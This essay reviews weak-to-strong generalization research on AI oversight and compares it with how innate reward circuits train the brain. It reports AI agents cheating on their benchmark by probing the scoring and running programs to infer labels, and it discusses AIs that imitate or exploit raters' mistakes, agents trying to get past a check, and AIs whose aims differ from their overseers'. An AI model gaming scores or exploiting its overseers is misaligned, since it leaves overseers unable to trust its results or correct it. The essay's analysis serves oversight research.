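For each task, Burns and colleagues trained a small model, the *weak supervisor*, on correct answers. The weak supervisor then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong. They trained a much larger model, the *strong student*, on those labels alone. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score, the *ceiling*, shows roughly what the large model can do when its supervisor makes no mistakes.

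Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable. If the ceiling were 62% and the student reached it, the PGR would be 1, but the student would still get 38% of the answers wrong.

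A student that copied its supervisor's labels perfectly would repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes and have a PGR of 0. So a positive PGR means that the student was more accurate than the labels it learned from.

### Good results on language, poor results on reward models

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about 10 million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Burns and colleagues gave the models 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The models also had to find the best move in chess puzzles and predict which reply people preferred in data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

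| Task | PGR from simple training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| **Language questions** | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| **Chess puzzles** | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| **Reward modelling** | Usually about 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | No clear improvement |

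Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing, although their training didn't indicate which labels were wrong. But they recovered the smallest share of the performance gap in reward modelling, the task closest to real oversight. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings will probably work poorly for superhuman models unless developers improve the method. They list the difference in results between the language questions and reward modelling as an open problem.

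The researchers also tried a chain of models, similar to the one Belrose and Pope propose, in which each model labelled new examples for the next larger one. This raised the PGR in chess, especially for the largest students. In early tests it helped only slightly with language questions and not at all with reward modelling. Chess students had done well only when the gap between them and their teacher was small, so it made sense to cross a large gap in several steps. In the other tasks, a larger gap had not lowered the PGR.

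In reward modelling, the PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2 when the student was first trained to predict the text of the conversations, including the bad replies, without labels showing which replies people preferred. Burns and colleagues suggest that this training makes the relevant concepts more prominent in the student, so weak labels can bring them out more easily.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

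The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. One way to detect this is to measure how often a student agrees with its supervisor. If the supervisor gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right, a perfect student will agree with it on exactly those questions. If a student agrees with it on 75% of the questions, both must be wrong on at least 15%. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often well above the supervisor's accuracy, in every task and for models of every size.

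Too much training made the problem worse. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even before it had seen every training example once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on language questions. But the experimenters needed the correct answers to find that moment, and people overseeing a superhuman AI might not have them.

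Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain part of this mathematically. They measure errors and disagreement by how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and prove that:

|student's error − supervisor's error| ≤ C × √(disagreement between them)

C is a constant. Training on weak labels reduces the disagreement, which lowers the limit on the student's gain. If training cuts the disagreement to a quarter, that limit falls by half. Disagreement alone does not guarantee a gain, because the same formula allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same amount.

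Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, even though larger models have more capacity to learn them. The researchers suggest that it may be hard for pretrained models to reproduce the errors of other, smaller models, at least from a limited number of examples.

The most effective method tested for reducing copying was an *auxiliary confidence loss*, a term added to the training objective that encourages the student to be confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagrees. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70%, the student's answer is "no", and training weights both answers equally. The target for "yes" is then 35%, halfway between 70% and 0%, so the student can keep its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly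 0.8. Smaller students did slightly worse with it, perhaps because their own answers were less reliable.

The method helps when a student is right to disagree with its supervisor. But an AI could also disagree with its overseers because it has different aims, and making it more confident would then make the problem worse.

### Why the real problem may be harder

Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their experiments may be too easy. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from so much human writing. If developers train such a model on human ratings, it might learn to say what a rater would say. The students in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting the answers of small language models. So even if larger students copy fewer mistakes from small models, the same may not be true of mistakes made by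 people.

The pretraining data also contains a great deal of human-level work, probably including simple science questions much like those in the tests. A superhuman model might have knowledge that no person has written down, such as a better way to tell whether code is safe, and weak labels might not bring it out as easily.

Burns and colleagues ran a small test of this second problem using pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students had learned from images without labels. The students did much better than AlexNet, which is evidence that the effect does not depend on having seen the answers in pretraining. However, the task was recognising what is in a picture, which people already do well.

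### How much pretraining a student needs

If students succeed by using what they already know, the effect should be absent early in pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved during pretraining. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two language models with about 7 billion weights each. The supervisors had about 1 billion weights, and the task was to judge which of two replies was more harmless or more helpful.

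The earliest checkpoints, roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later checkpoints improved, overtook their supervisors and then levelled off. The pattern was similar for both models and both kinds of judgment, so it is probably not peculiar to one model.

A checkpoint also did better if a *linear probe*, which takes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity, could identify the correct judgment. For Pythia on harmlessness, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the students' results. This is probably partly a result of the method, because Yao, Wang and colleagues left the pretrained network unchanged and trained only a simple readout on top of it, which made the student much like a probe.

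They also prove a theorem about a much simpler learner. The correct rule can be pictured as an arrow in a space with a very large number of dimensions, and the student's current rule as another arrow that training turns. If the student's arrow starts in a random direction, it is typically almost perpendicular to the correct one. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means a perfect match, it scores only about 1/√10,000, or 0.01, in 10,000 dimensions. For the difficult kind of rule they consider, if the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, training cannot pick out such a faint signal from the noise, even if every label is correct.

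Pretraining gives the student a better starting direction. In the theorem, it finds the direction in which the data vary most. If that is close enough to the correct direction, the student starts in a region where the pull towards the correct rule is stronger than the pull of the supervisor's mistakes. Its error then shrinks until the two pulls balance. The limit on the remaining error, measured as a squared distance, includes this term:

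2φ² / μ²

Here φ is the largest bias that the supervisor's mistakes add to a training step, and μ is the strength of the pull towards the correct rule. Halving the supervisor's bias cuts the term to a quarter, but more training on the same labels doesn't reduce it. In their simulations, well-placed students quickly overtook the supervisor but fell back towards its level after much longer training. Burns and colleagues had earlier seen a similar decline in real language models.

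The theorem assumes that pretraining has already pointed the student in roughly the right direction, which is the hardest thing to know about a real model. Its guarantee also holds only very close to the correct direction, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the calculated cases, although students in the simulations could succeed from about 50 degrees away. The theorem limits the student's error but does not prove that a particular supervisor's error is larger. The checkpoints are therefore better evidence that pretraining matters for language models, while the theorem offers a possible reason.

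### Students that are no stronger than their teachers

A student can also outperform its teacher without pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves this for a student with the same capacity and training method as its teacher. Both use linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The teacher learns from noisy data, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions for new inputs.

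Whether the student does better than its teacher depends on how many of the teacher's predictions it is trained on. With a limited number, it can't copy the teacher exactly, and it may learn more of the real pattern than of the noise. Suppose the teacher knows the whole pattern but has also learned noise that gives it an error of 10, while a student that learned none of the pattern would have an error of 20. With very few predictions, a student might still have 10 points of error from the part of the pattern it hasn't learned and 1 from copied noise, for a total of 11. With more predictions, it might have 1 point from the pattern and 5 from the noise, for a total of 6, which is better than the teacher. With enough predictions, it copies the teacher exactly and has an error of 10.

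Zeinalpour and Najafi did not study language models themselves, but they cite a large study by Busbridge and colleagues that did. In that study, too, the student's advantage eventually disappeared as the teacher labelled more examples.

Greater capacity can help as well. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses how a student can beat its supervisor by learning nonlinear features. Its theory does not rely on pretraining, so pretraining is not strictly necessary for the effect. Yao, Wang and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to language models, and Zeinalpour and Najafi regard pretraining as a separate source of improvement, not a rival explanation.

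But the source of the improvement matters a great deal for oversight, because a student that only filters out its teacher's random errors cannot discover something the teacher never knew. Raters who can't recognise unsafe code therefore need a student that already knows how to recognise it.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) shows how a weak supervisor could bring out such knowledge. In their model, pretraining has narrowed a task down to a small part of the space of possible ideas, but the student does not know which idea in that part is right. A weak supervisor that specialises in the task can teach the student which one it is. The number of examples needed depends on the size of the small part, not the whole space. If the whole space has 10,000 dimensions and the small part has 100, the student needs on the order of 100^1.5, or 1,000, examples, ignoring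 constants and some slower-growing factors.

The student also keeps most of its knowledge of other tasks, whereas standard fine-tuning in the same setup can make it forget tasks similar to the new one. The proof covers only two-layer networks, and Awano and Suzuki tested it on artificial data. The proof makes Burns and colleagues' hope for large language models more plausible, but it is not evidence that those models work this way.

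### Why the most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Suppose one supervisor mislabels 20% of examples at random, and another mislabels 10%, always because it prefers the longer reply. A student can easily learn to prefer longer replies, so it may copy all of the second supervisor's mistakes. Random mistakes follow no pattern, and with enough examples they tend to cancel out. The less accurate supervisor could therefore produce the better student. Burns and colleagues found some support for this in early experiments, where students did better when their supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

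Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general result for linear learners, that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors pass to the student. In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

They also show that developers cannot always tell which supervisor to trust by comparing the supervisors' answers. They construct two situations in which the supervisors give the same answers, but the student should give more weight to a different supervisor in each. Developers cannot tell the two situations apart with any amount of unlabelled data, so they need some correct labels. They may not need many, because the labels only have to show which supervisor to trust, not teach the whole task. This is still a serious difficulty for tasks in which people can't check any of the answers.

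### AI agents that search for better methods

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that AI agents had made rapid progress on the problem. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The student had about 4 billion weights and the supervisor half a billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000.

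One of their methods, which reached 0.78, treats each weak label as uncertain evidence. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses reply B and is right about 70% of the time on similar examples. The odds in favour of A fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1 (4 × 0.3/0.7), so A still has a 63% chance of being better. The student trains on these corrected probabilities, then the method uses the improved student to estimate them again.

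The agents also cheated. On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the supervisor. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from how the score changed. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks but, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they detected and disqualified these entries.

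Even without cheating, the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method works. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so they could gradually fit their methods to the test. Calculating the score also required correct answers, so developers who could not check an AI's work would not have such a score to guide their search for a method.

### What transfers to new tasks

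The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on tasks the agents had not designed them for. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in maths and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human researchers' result in coding. The other reached 0.75 in maths but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much poorer for code. In these tests the researchers could adjust each method's settings but not its design.

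They then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that corrects the labels' probabilities, so the method that reached 0.97 may not have been tested at this scale. They think that the trial failed because Sonnet's initial judgments of the replies were too weak to correct the labels, and that a better way of getting those judgments might have helped.

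Simpler methods also have trouble with new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one collection of human preferences and tested them on others with the same broad aim, such as harmlessness. The students had about 8 billion weights and their supervisors had 1 to 2 billion. One student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of more than 15 on its original data but did slightly worse than its supervisor on another collection.

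A PGR that high shows a weakness in the measure. If the ceiling is only 0.1 percentage points above the supervisor and the student gains 1.5 points, the student has beaten the ceiling model and the PGR is 15, even though the gain may be very small.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels damages general knowledge the student gained in pretraining. They tested a method that penalises the student when its internal activity moves too far from its pretrained state. In one comparison, this raised the student's advantage over its supervisor on new data from 0.60 to 4.41 percentage points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. But one student trained this way gained 0.33 points on its original data and fell 2.61 points below its supervisor on another collection.

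### Students that learn by reinforcement

In most of these experiments, the student learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, not from rewards for its own answers. Burns and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning, and they left open whether a reward model that had learned from a weak supervisor would still work when used to train another AI.

Several studies from 2026 let the student act, although they test only parts of that question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) examined reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards based on a substitute for the correct answer. Success depended largely on what the model had learned beforehand. Some models quickly earned high rewards for correct answers that their reasoning did not support, which suggests that they had memorised the answers. Training the models on worked examples of reasoning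 before reinforcement learning made them generalise again. Further pretraining on such material helped more, but only when combined with the worked examples.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) bases the student's reward on how reinforcement learning has changed a small teacher. If the teacher gave a word a 10% chance before that training and 20% afterward, the student gets a reward of ln(0.2/0.1), about 0.69, for using the word in the same place. A drop from 20% to 10% would give a reward of −0.69. The student learns which way the teacher improved, so it does not have to copy the teacher's weaker answers. This worked better than training the student with the same number of steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, and it used much less computing power. It can fail when the student gets into situations where the teacher's improvement is no longer a useful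 guide.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) gives the small model a more limited role. The student still learns from its own answers, and an automatic checker determines whether they are right. The change in the small model only adjusts how strongly the student learns from each part of an answer. The small model therefore never has to judge the student's work, whereas people rating a million lines of code would have to judge the code.

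## Where the experiments and the brain predict different things

If the cortex learns from the reward system as a strong student learns from a weak supervisor, the experiments on language models should predict something about people and animals. Some of these predictions fit the brain, and others seem to conflict with it. Researchers have published a detailed comparison between infancy and pretraining, and Burns and colleagues have compared their small supervisors with human raters. The other comparisons are inferences from separate evidence on language models and brains, and nobody seems to have tested them directly.

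### A cortex with no pretraining

Yao and colleagues found that language models from the earliest part of pretraining did no better than their supervisors. On Byrnes's account, a newborn's cortex is in a similar position, because its first outputs are random. If the same result held for the brain, the cortex could not outdo the innate circuits that train it. Yet a child soon learns to fear traffic, which no innate circuit can recognise.

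One explanation is that infants get their pretraining through their senses. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, propose that babies spend their first months on *self-supervised learning*, which is finding patterns in the data itself, as a language model does when it learns to predict the next word. A *foundation model* is a large network trained this way that developers can adapt to many tasks.

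Cusack and colleagues begin with how long human babies stay helpless. A horse can walk on the day it is born, while a child usually takes about a year. A comparison of 271 steps in brain development across 18 mammals placed human birth relatively late in the sequence. This counts against the common explanation that babies are born with immature brains because mothers have to give birth while the head still fits through the pelvis. Brain scans of newborns also show networks similar to those of adults, and between two and nine months an infant's brain begins to respond selectively to faces, places and bodies. Cusack and colleagues conclude that the brain is already learning during this period.

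An infant has few labels to learn from, since she knows hardly any words before eight months, and she can do little that anyone could reward. But she hears sounds before birth, and afterwards, by one estimate, she sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or about 1.3 million in her first year. Simulated robots are a second example. A network that learns to walk by reward has to start again to learn another movement, but one that has first learned by observing, without acting, adapts to new movements much more easily.

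Learning without labels can produce useful concepts, at least in machines. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that image models trained this way formed broad categories that modestly matched people's. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* found that such models could solve the same object recognition tasks as newly hatched chicks. The students that outperformed AlexNet had also learned from unlabelled images. These results don't show that infants learn this way, but they make the explanation plausible.

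Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu (2025), in *‘Helpless’ infants are active, goal-directed agents*, agree that infants learn from patterns in what they sense, but deny that this learning has a separate stage. Infants learn by reinforcement within weeks of birth and cry in order to get a response. At three months, what they have done with their own hands already changes what they expect other people to do. Babies who walk early also tend to talk earlier, which is if anything the opposite of what we would expect if a long period without action were useful, since early walkers should then do worse later.

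Their reply is a serious problem for the idea of two stages, but less so for the comparison with weak supervision. A reward can bring out a concept if the learner already has it when the reward arrives, even if other rewards came earlier. Puberty is the clearest case, because the new drive arrives after ten years of learning. Millidge suggests in *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment* that the fear of death may work similarly, since it attaches to a concept the child has already learned.

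The brain's reward signal can attach to the wrong concept. *What can fetish research tell us*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that some men want to kiss women's feet instead of having sex with them. Modern life doesn't obviously explain this, because women had feet in the ancestral environment too. A simple signal that arrives late may pick out a neighbouring concept instead of the intended one, and developers run the same risk when they rate a pretrained model.

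Innate circuits may also influence the pretraining. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes suggests that a young learner needs innate curiosity, and probably a drive to attend to people and speech. With curiosity alone, it might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. The content of pretraining mattered for language models too. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, how well a probe could find the relevant concept predicted a student's success better than the usual measure of pretraining quality. So even plenty of sensory learning would not be enough for an infant unless it gave her concepts her drives could use.

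A rival explanation is that evolution did the pretraining. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that people inherit something like a pretrained model, and that training a network from random weights may be more like evolution than like an adult learning something new. According to Western Sydney University's *Researchers trained an AI model to ‘think’ like a baby*, infants begin with some expectations about how objects behave. But a baby who shows such an expectation at three months could already have learned it. Inherited pretraining would also remove the conflict with the experiments, but it would weaken the brain as a precedent, because the genome would have supplied some of what reward seems to achieve.

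The result for language models may also not extend to brains. Yao and colleagues trained only a simple readout, so an early checkpoint could not form better concepts while it learned from its supervisor, but a child's cortex keeps changing. Untrained students also beat their teachers in some mathematical models.

Sensory learning is the better-supported explanation, since both sides of the dispute about infants accept that it happens early. It is compatible with some innate knowledge and with the narrower reading of the experiments. Whichever explanation is right, developers should check that a model already has the concept they want weak ratings to bring out before they rely on those ratings.

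### Decades of feedback

Long training on weak labels tends to pull a student back towards its supervisor's mistakes. If the brain worked the same way, people would come to want whatever sets off their innate circuits, and this effect would be strongest in older people.

Byrnes expects a version of this in any AI that keeps learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he writes that learning steadily reshapes the AI's sense of what is valuable until that sense predicts the reward function as literally written. Addiction looks like an example of this in people. But many people also pursue research, gardening or a religion for decades, and continued reward does not wear these aims away.

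The number of labels may explain the difference. In the simplest model that Zeinalpour and Najafi study, a student copies its teacher exactly only once it has about as many labels as adjustable weights. A 30-year-old has been awake for roughly 630 million seconds. Even at ten reward signals a second, she would have received only about 6 billion, while her brain has around 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 per signal. By that standard, she has received far too few signals to copy her reward system exactly. However, large language models also have far more weights than the labels they receive in these experiments, and they still copy mistakes, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

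A more convincing difference is that innate circuits often give no signal. Suppose a supervisor knows the answers to 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If it guesses the rest, about 20 of its labels will be wrong, and a student that trains for long enough may learn them all. If it leaves the other 40 questions blank, the student has no wrong labels to copy, however long it trains. The student might still generalize badly from the 60 correct answers, but nothing pushes it towards a particular mistake.

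Burns and colleagues call the second arrangement "easy-to-hard generalization", and the brain seems closer to it. The sense of taste, for example, doesn't evaluate mortgages. It does make mistakes about food, though, since an artificial sweetener tastes sweet even to someone who knows it contains no sugar.

This suggests that raters should be able to say when they can't judge an answer, and that developers should leave those answers out of training. That would help only if raters knew when they couldn't judge an answer, and someone looking at unsafe code that appears safe may feel no doubt.

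### A larger cortex

Larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language questions but less on chess puzzles. If the brain resembles the language case, reward circuits should steer a large cortex better than a small one, but if it resembles the chess case, humans should be harder to steer than other animals.

The gap has grown. The telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, is about 0.3 times the size of the rest of the brain in frogs and about 6.7 times in humans. This ratio is only a rough guide, because the rest of the brain includes the cerebellum, which also learns.

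It is much harder to say whether steering has improved or worsened, because the answer depends on what counts as success. Contraception and hunger strikes suggest that it has worsened, as in the chess result, since no other animal overrides its drives in such elaborate ways. The size of the human population suggests that it has improved, as in the result for language questions.

Cusack and colleagues give one reason to expect the more hopeful pattern. Larger artificial networks benefit more from self-supervised pretraining, so a larger cortex might benefit more from infancy and have better concepts ready when a reward arrives. But they acknowledge that macaques, which are helpless for a shorter time, seem to represent what they see much as people do.

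Burns and colleagues could keep the supervisor the same and change only the student, but species also differ in their drives. Comparing related animals would reduce this problem but not remove it. Byrnes gives figures for the telencephalon of 51% in chickens and 77% in some parrots, and comparing these birds would avoid the human complications of contraception and politics. Researchers would still need a common measure of how well each bird's drives steer it.

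The brain therefore gives developers no reason to expect either pattern. They can look for a trend by training students of several sizes on tasks with known answers, but the trend might change on tasks that nobody can check. In reward modelling, the task most like human oversight, larger students showed no clear improvement.

### Choosing what gets rewarded

Most of the students learned from a fixed set of examples that the experimenters had chosen. Animals decide where to look and what to do, so they partly choose their own training data.

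This can improve learning. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self‐Supervised Object Learning* used recordings of where 38 toddlers looked. Models that learned from the parts of the scene the toddlers looked at recognised objects better than models that learned from randomly chosen parts or were trained without any eye movements. Infants choose their feedback as well as their data. According to Zettersten and colleagues, between two and five months old, babies begin to make sounds specifically to get adults to answer, and the answers help them learn to speak.

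The same freedom makes an overseer's mistakes matter more. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible answers and wrongly gives its highest scores to ten bad ones. An AI that can try all 1,000 and keep the one with the highest score will always give a bad answer. Testing the reward model on a fixed random sample of those answers would not reveal this problem, because the model would be right 99% of the time.

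In animals, this freedom can lead to exploitation or prevent it. A rat that finds the lever keeps pressing it, but a person who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to want it. People can also avoid useful corrections. Someone afraid of dogs who always crosses the road to avoid them won't find out that most dogs are friendly.

An AI trained by reinforcement is more like the animals than like the students in most of the experiments, so those experiments probably make weak supervision look safer than it is. In some of the newer studies, models that produced their own answers learned to earn high rewards without sound reasoning, which supports this concern. Unlike the hypothalamus, developers can collect the answers an AI has settled on, have people examine them closely and correct the reward before training continues.

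### How much the learner knows about its overseer

Burns and colleagues warn that an AI that can predict its raters may simply imitate them, including their mistakes. Earlier theoretical work calls such an AI a "human simulator". The student models in the experiments had only small language models to imitate, so Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest models as a check, because human mistakes might be easier for a model to predict.

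The cortex seems to have little information about the hypothalamus. There is little direct evidence on this, but it would explain why people describe their own drives so poorly. Psychologists have proposed many different lists of basic human motives, and nobody can yet write down the circuit behind compassion. Olds discovered where electrical stimulation is rewarding by accident, when he missed his target, and not by feeling where his own reward circuits were. Byrnes adds that nobody should expect each innate circuit to match a word for an emotion.

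A learner can predict its overseer's responses without knowing how the overseer works. The brain's estimates of value and Byrnes's Thought Assessors both do this, as does a student model trained on its supervisor's labels. A person knows that a cake will taste good and that a cliff edge will frighten her, but she can't easily work out, from knowledge of the brain circuit behind these reactions, which unfamiliar thing would fool it.

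That protection is weaker than it used to be. Scientists developed appetite drugs by studying the body from outside and learning what they could not have learned by introspection. A language model starts with much of this outside knowledge about people, because its training text includes a lot of psychology, advertising and confessions. It could therefore predict a rater's mistakes before it had any examples of them.

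An AI can cause trouble even when it understands its overseer poorly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to get past a check that probably did not exist. Developers can keep some details of their scoring secret, but they cannot hide human nature from a system that learned from human writing. The comparison with the brain is weakest on this point, because the brain's reward circuits have seldom had to deal with a learner that understood them.

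### A score for a chick

Performance gap recovered measures how far a student outdoes its supervisor, and the same measure would be useful for a brain. Imprinting is a good case to try because experimenters can measure the innate preference separately, in chicks raised in the dark or chicks with forebrain damage. That preference would give the weak supervisor's score.

Suppose, with invented figures, that dark-reared chicks choose a stuffed hen over a red box 60% of the time, and that chicks which have spent time with the box choose the box 80% of the time. If the chick's goal is to follow a hen, the supervisor scores 60% and the student only 20%. With a ceiling of 100%:

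PGR = (20 − 60) / (100 − 60) = −1

If the goal is to follow the first conspicuous object the chick saw, the supervisor scores 40% and the student 80%:

PGR = (80 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.67

The birds made the same choices in both calculations, so whether their learning failed badly or succeeded fairly well depends on the goal it is measured against. Imprinting alone does not show which goal is right, because evolution favoured chicks that stayed near their mothers, but the circuits attach a chick to whatever it sees.

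Even if everyone agrees on the goal, the ceiling is hard to measure. Burns and colleagues measured it by training a second copy of the same model on correct answers, but nobody can copy a chick, so the 100% ceiling was only an assumption. If the best possible chick would choose correctly 90% of the time, the second PGR rises from 0.67 to 0.8. Researchers could copy one of the artificial networks that solve the chicks' recognition tasks and train the copy on correct answers. That would give them a ceiling for the network, but they would first have to decide which object was correct.

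There is even less agreement about the ceiling for people. Reproductive fitness, innate drives and considered values can each give a different one, and a couple who choose to have no children might score well on one measure and badly on another. So nobody can say whether the brain closes half of the gap or nearly all of it. People who oversee a highly capable AI will have a different difficulty, because they may know what they want from it but lack the correct answers needed to calculate the score.

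### The predictions side by side

The table gives each prediction along with the evidence from both sides. The first column shows whether the comparison is published or an inference.

| Comparison | Prediction for the brain | Experimental result | Brain evidence | What an overseer of AI should expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Head start.** Cusack and colleagues compare infancy with pretraining. The link to weak supervision is an inference. | An untrained cortex should not outdo its innate circuits. | Students beat their supervisors only after enough pretraining. | Infants learn a great deal from their senses, but rewards act at the same time and some knowledge may be innate. | Weak ratings work best when the model already has the right concept. |
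| **Duration.** Byrnes predicts drift in AI that keeps learning. The comparison with weak labels is an inference. | Decades of reward should pull people towards their circuits' mistakes. | Long training on weak labels often made students worse. | Mixed. Addiction fits, but many aims last for life. | More ratings can do harm, especially where raters are guessing. |
| **Gap.** Inference. | A larger cortex should be easier to steer if the brain is like the language questions, and harder if it is like chess. | PGR rose with student size on language questions and fell on chess. | Unknown, because species have no common measure of steering. | No general rule. The trend has to be measured for each kind of task. |
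| **Channel.** Inference. | A learner that chooses its actions should find mistakes that fixed data would not reveal. | Most students had fixed data. Some that learned by reinforcement earned rewards without sound reasoning. | Choice helps toddlers learn, and lets people either find or avoid drugs. | A reward model that is accurate on fixed data may fail once an AI trains against it. |
| **Imitation.** Burns and colleagues make the comparison with human raters. The comparison with the hypothalamus is an inference. | A cortex that knows little about its reward circuits should seldom work out how to fool them. | Larger students copied fewer mistakes, but had no practice at predicting small models. | People predict their own reactions well but know little about the circuits behind them. | An AI that understands people may copy or exploit their mistakes more than the experiments suggest. |
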